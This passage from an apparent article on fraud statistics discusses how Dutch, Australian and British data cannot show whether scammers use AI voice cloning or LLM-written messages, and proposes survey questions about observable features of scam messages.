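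Checks on transfers can also change how people pay. If banks question large transfers, scammers may ask for several small ones, or for payment by card or cryptocurrency. Part of the loss would then move to another category or leave the bank statistics, even though the victim lost just as much.

### Whether anyone asks about AI

The Dutch questionnaire has one answer option that involves AI. People who fell for a scammer posing as a relative or friend can report that the scammer imitated that person's voice, which the form labels "voice cloning". CBS doesn't offer this option to people who recognised such a call and hung up, so even a full set of answers couldn't show whether cloned voices fool more people than text messages do.

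As with complaints, victims can seldom tell whether an LLM wrote the text, so a survey question such as "Did the scammer use AI?" would mostly measure what respondents believe about scams in general. A victim could discover that a voice was faked by speaking to the real relative afterwards, but might still not know whether software or a human mimic had produced it.

The Australian releases don't report anything about AI, and bank records can't show who or what wrote to the victim. Tennant writes that criminals' use of AI is driving much of the growth in British fraud, but the case and loss totals can't confirm this.

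Surveys could avoid the problem by asking about things respondents can observe, such as how many scam messages they received in the past week, whether the last one used their name or employer, and how long they talked to the scammer. If CBS added such questions to its next survey, a rise in the weekly count would point to greater volume, and a higher response rate among people who received a similar number of similar messages would point to greater persuasiveness. Asking about a shorter period would also make the count more accurate, but far fewer people would have lost money in that time, so the survey would still need the 12-month question for losses.
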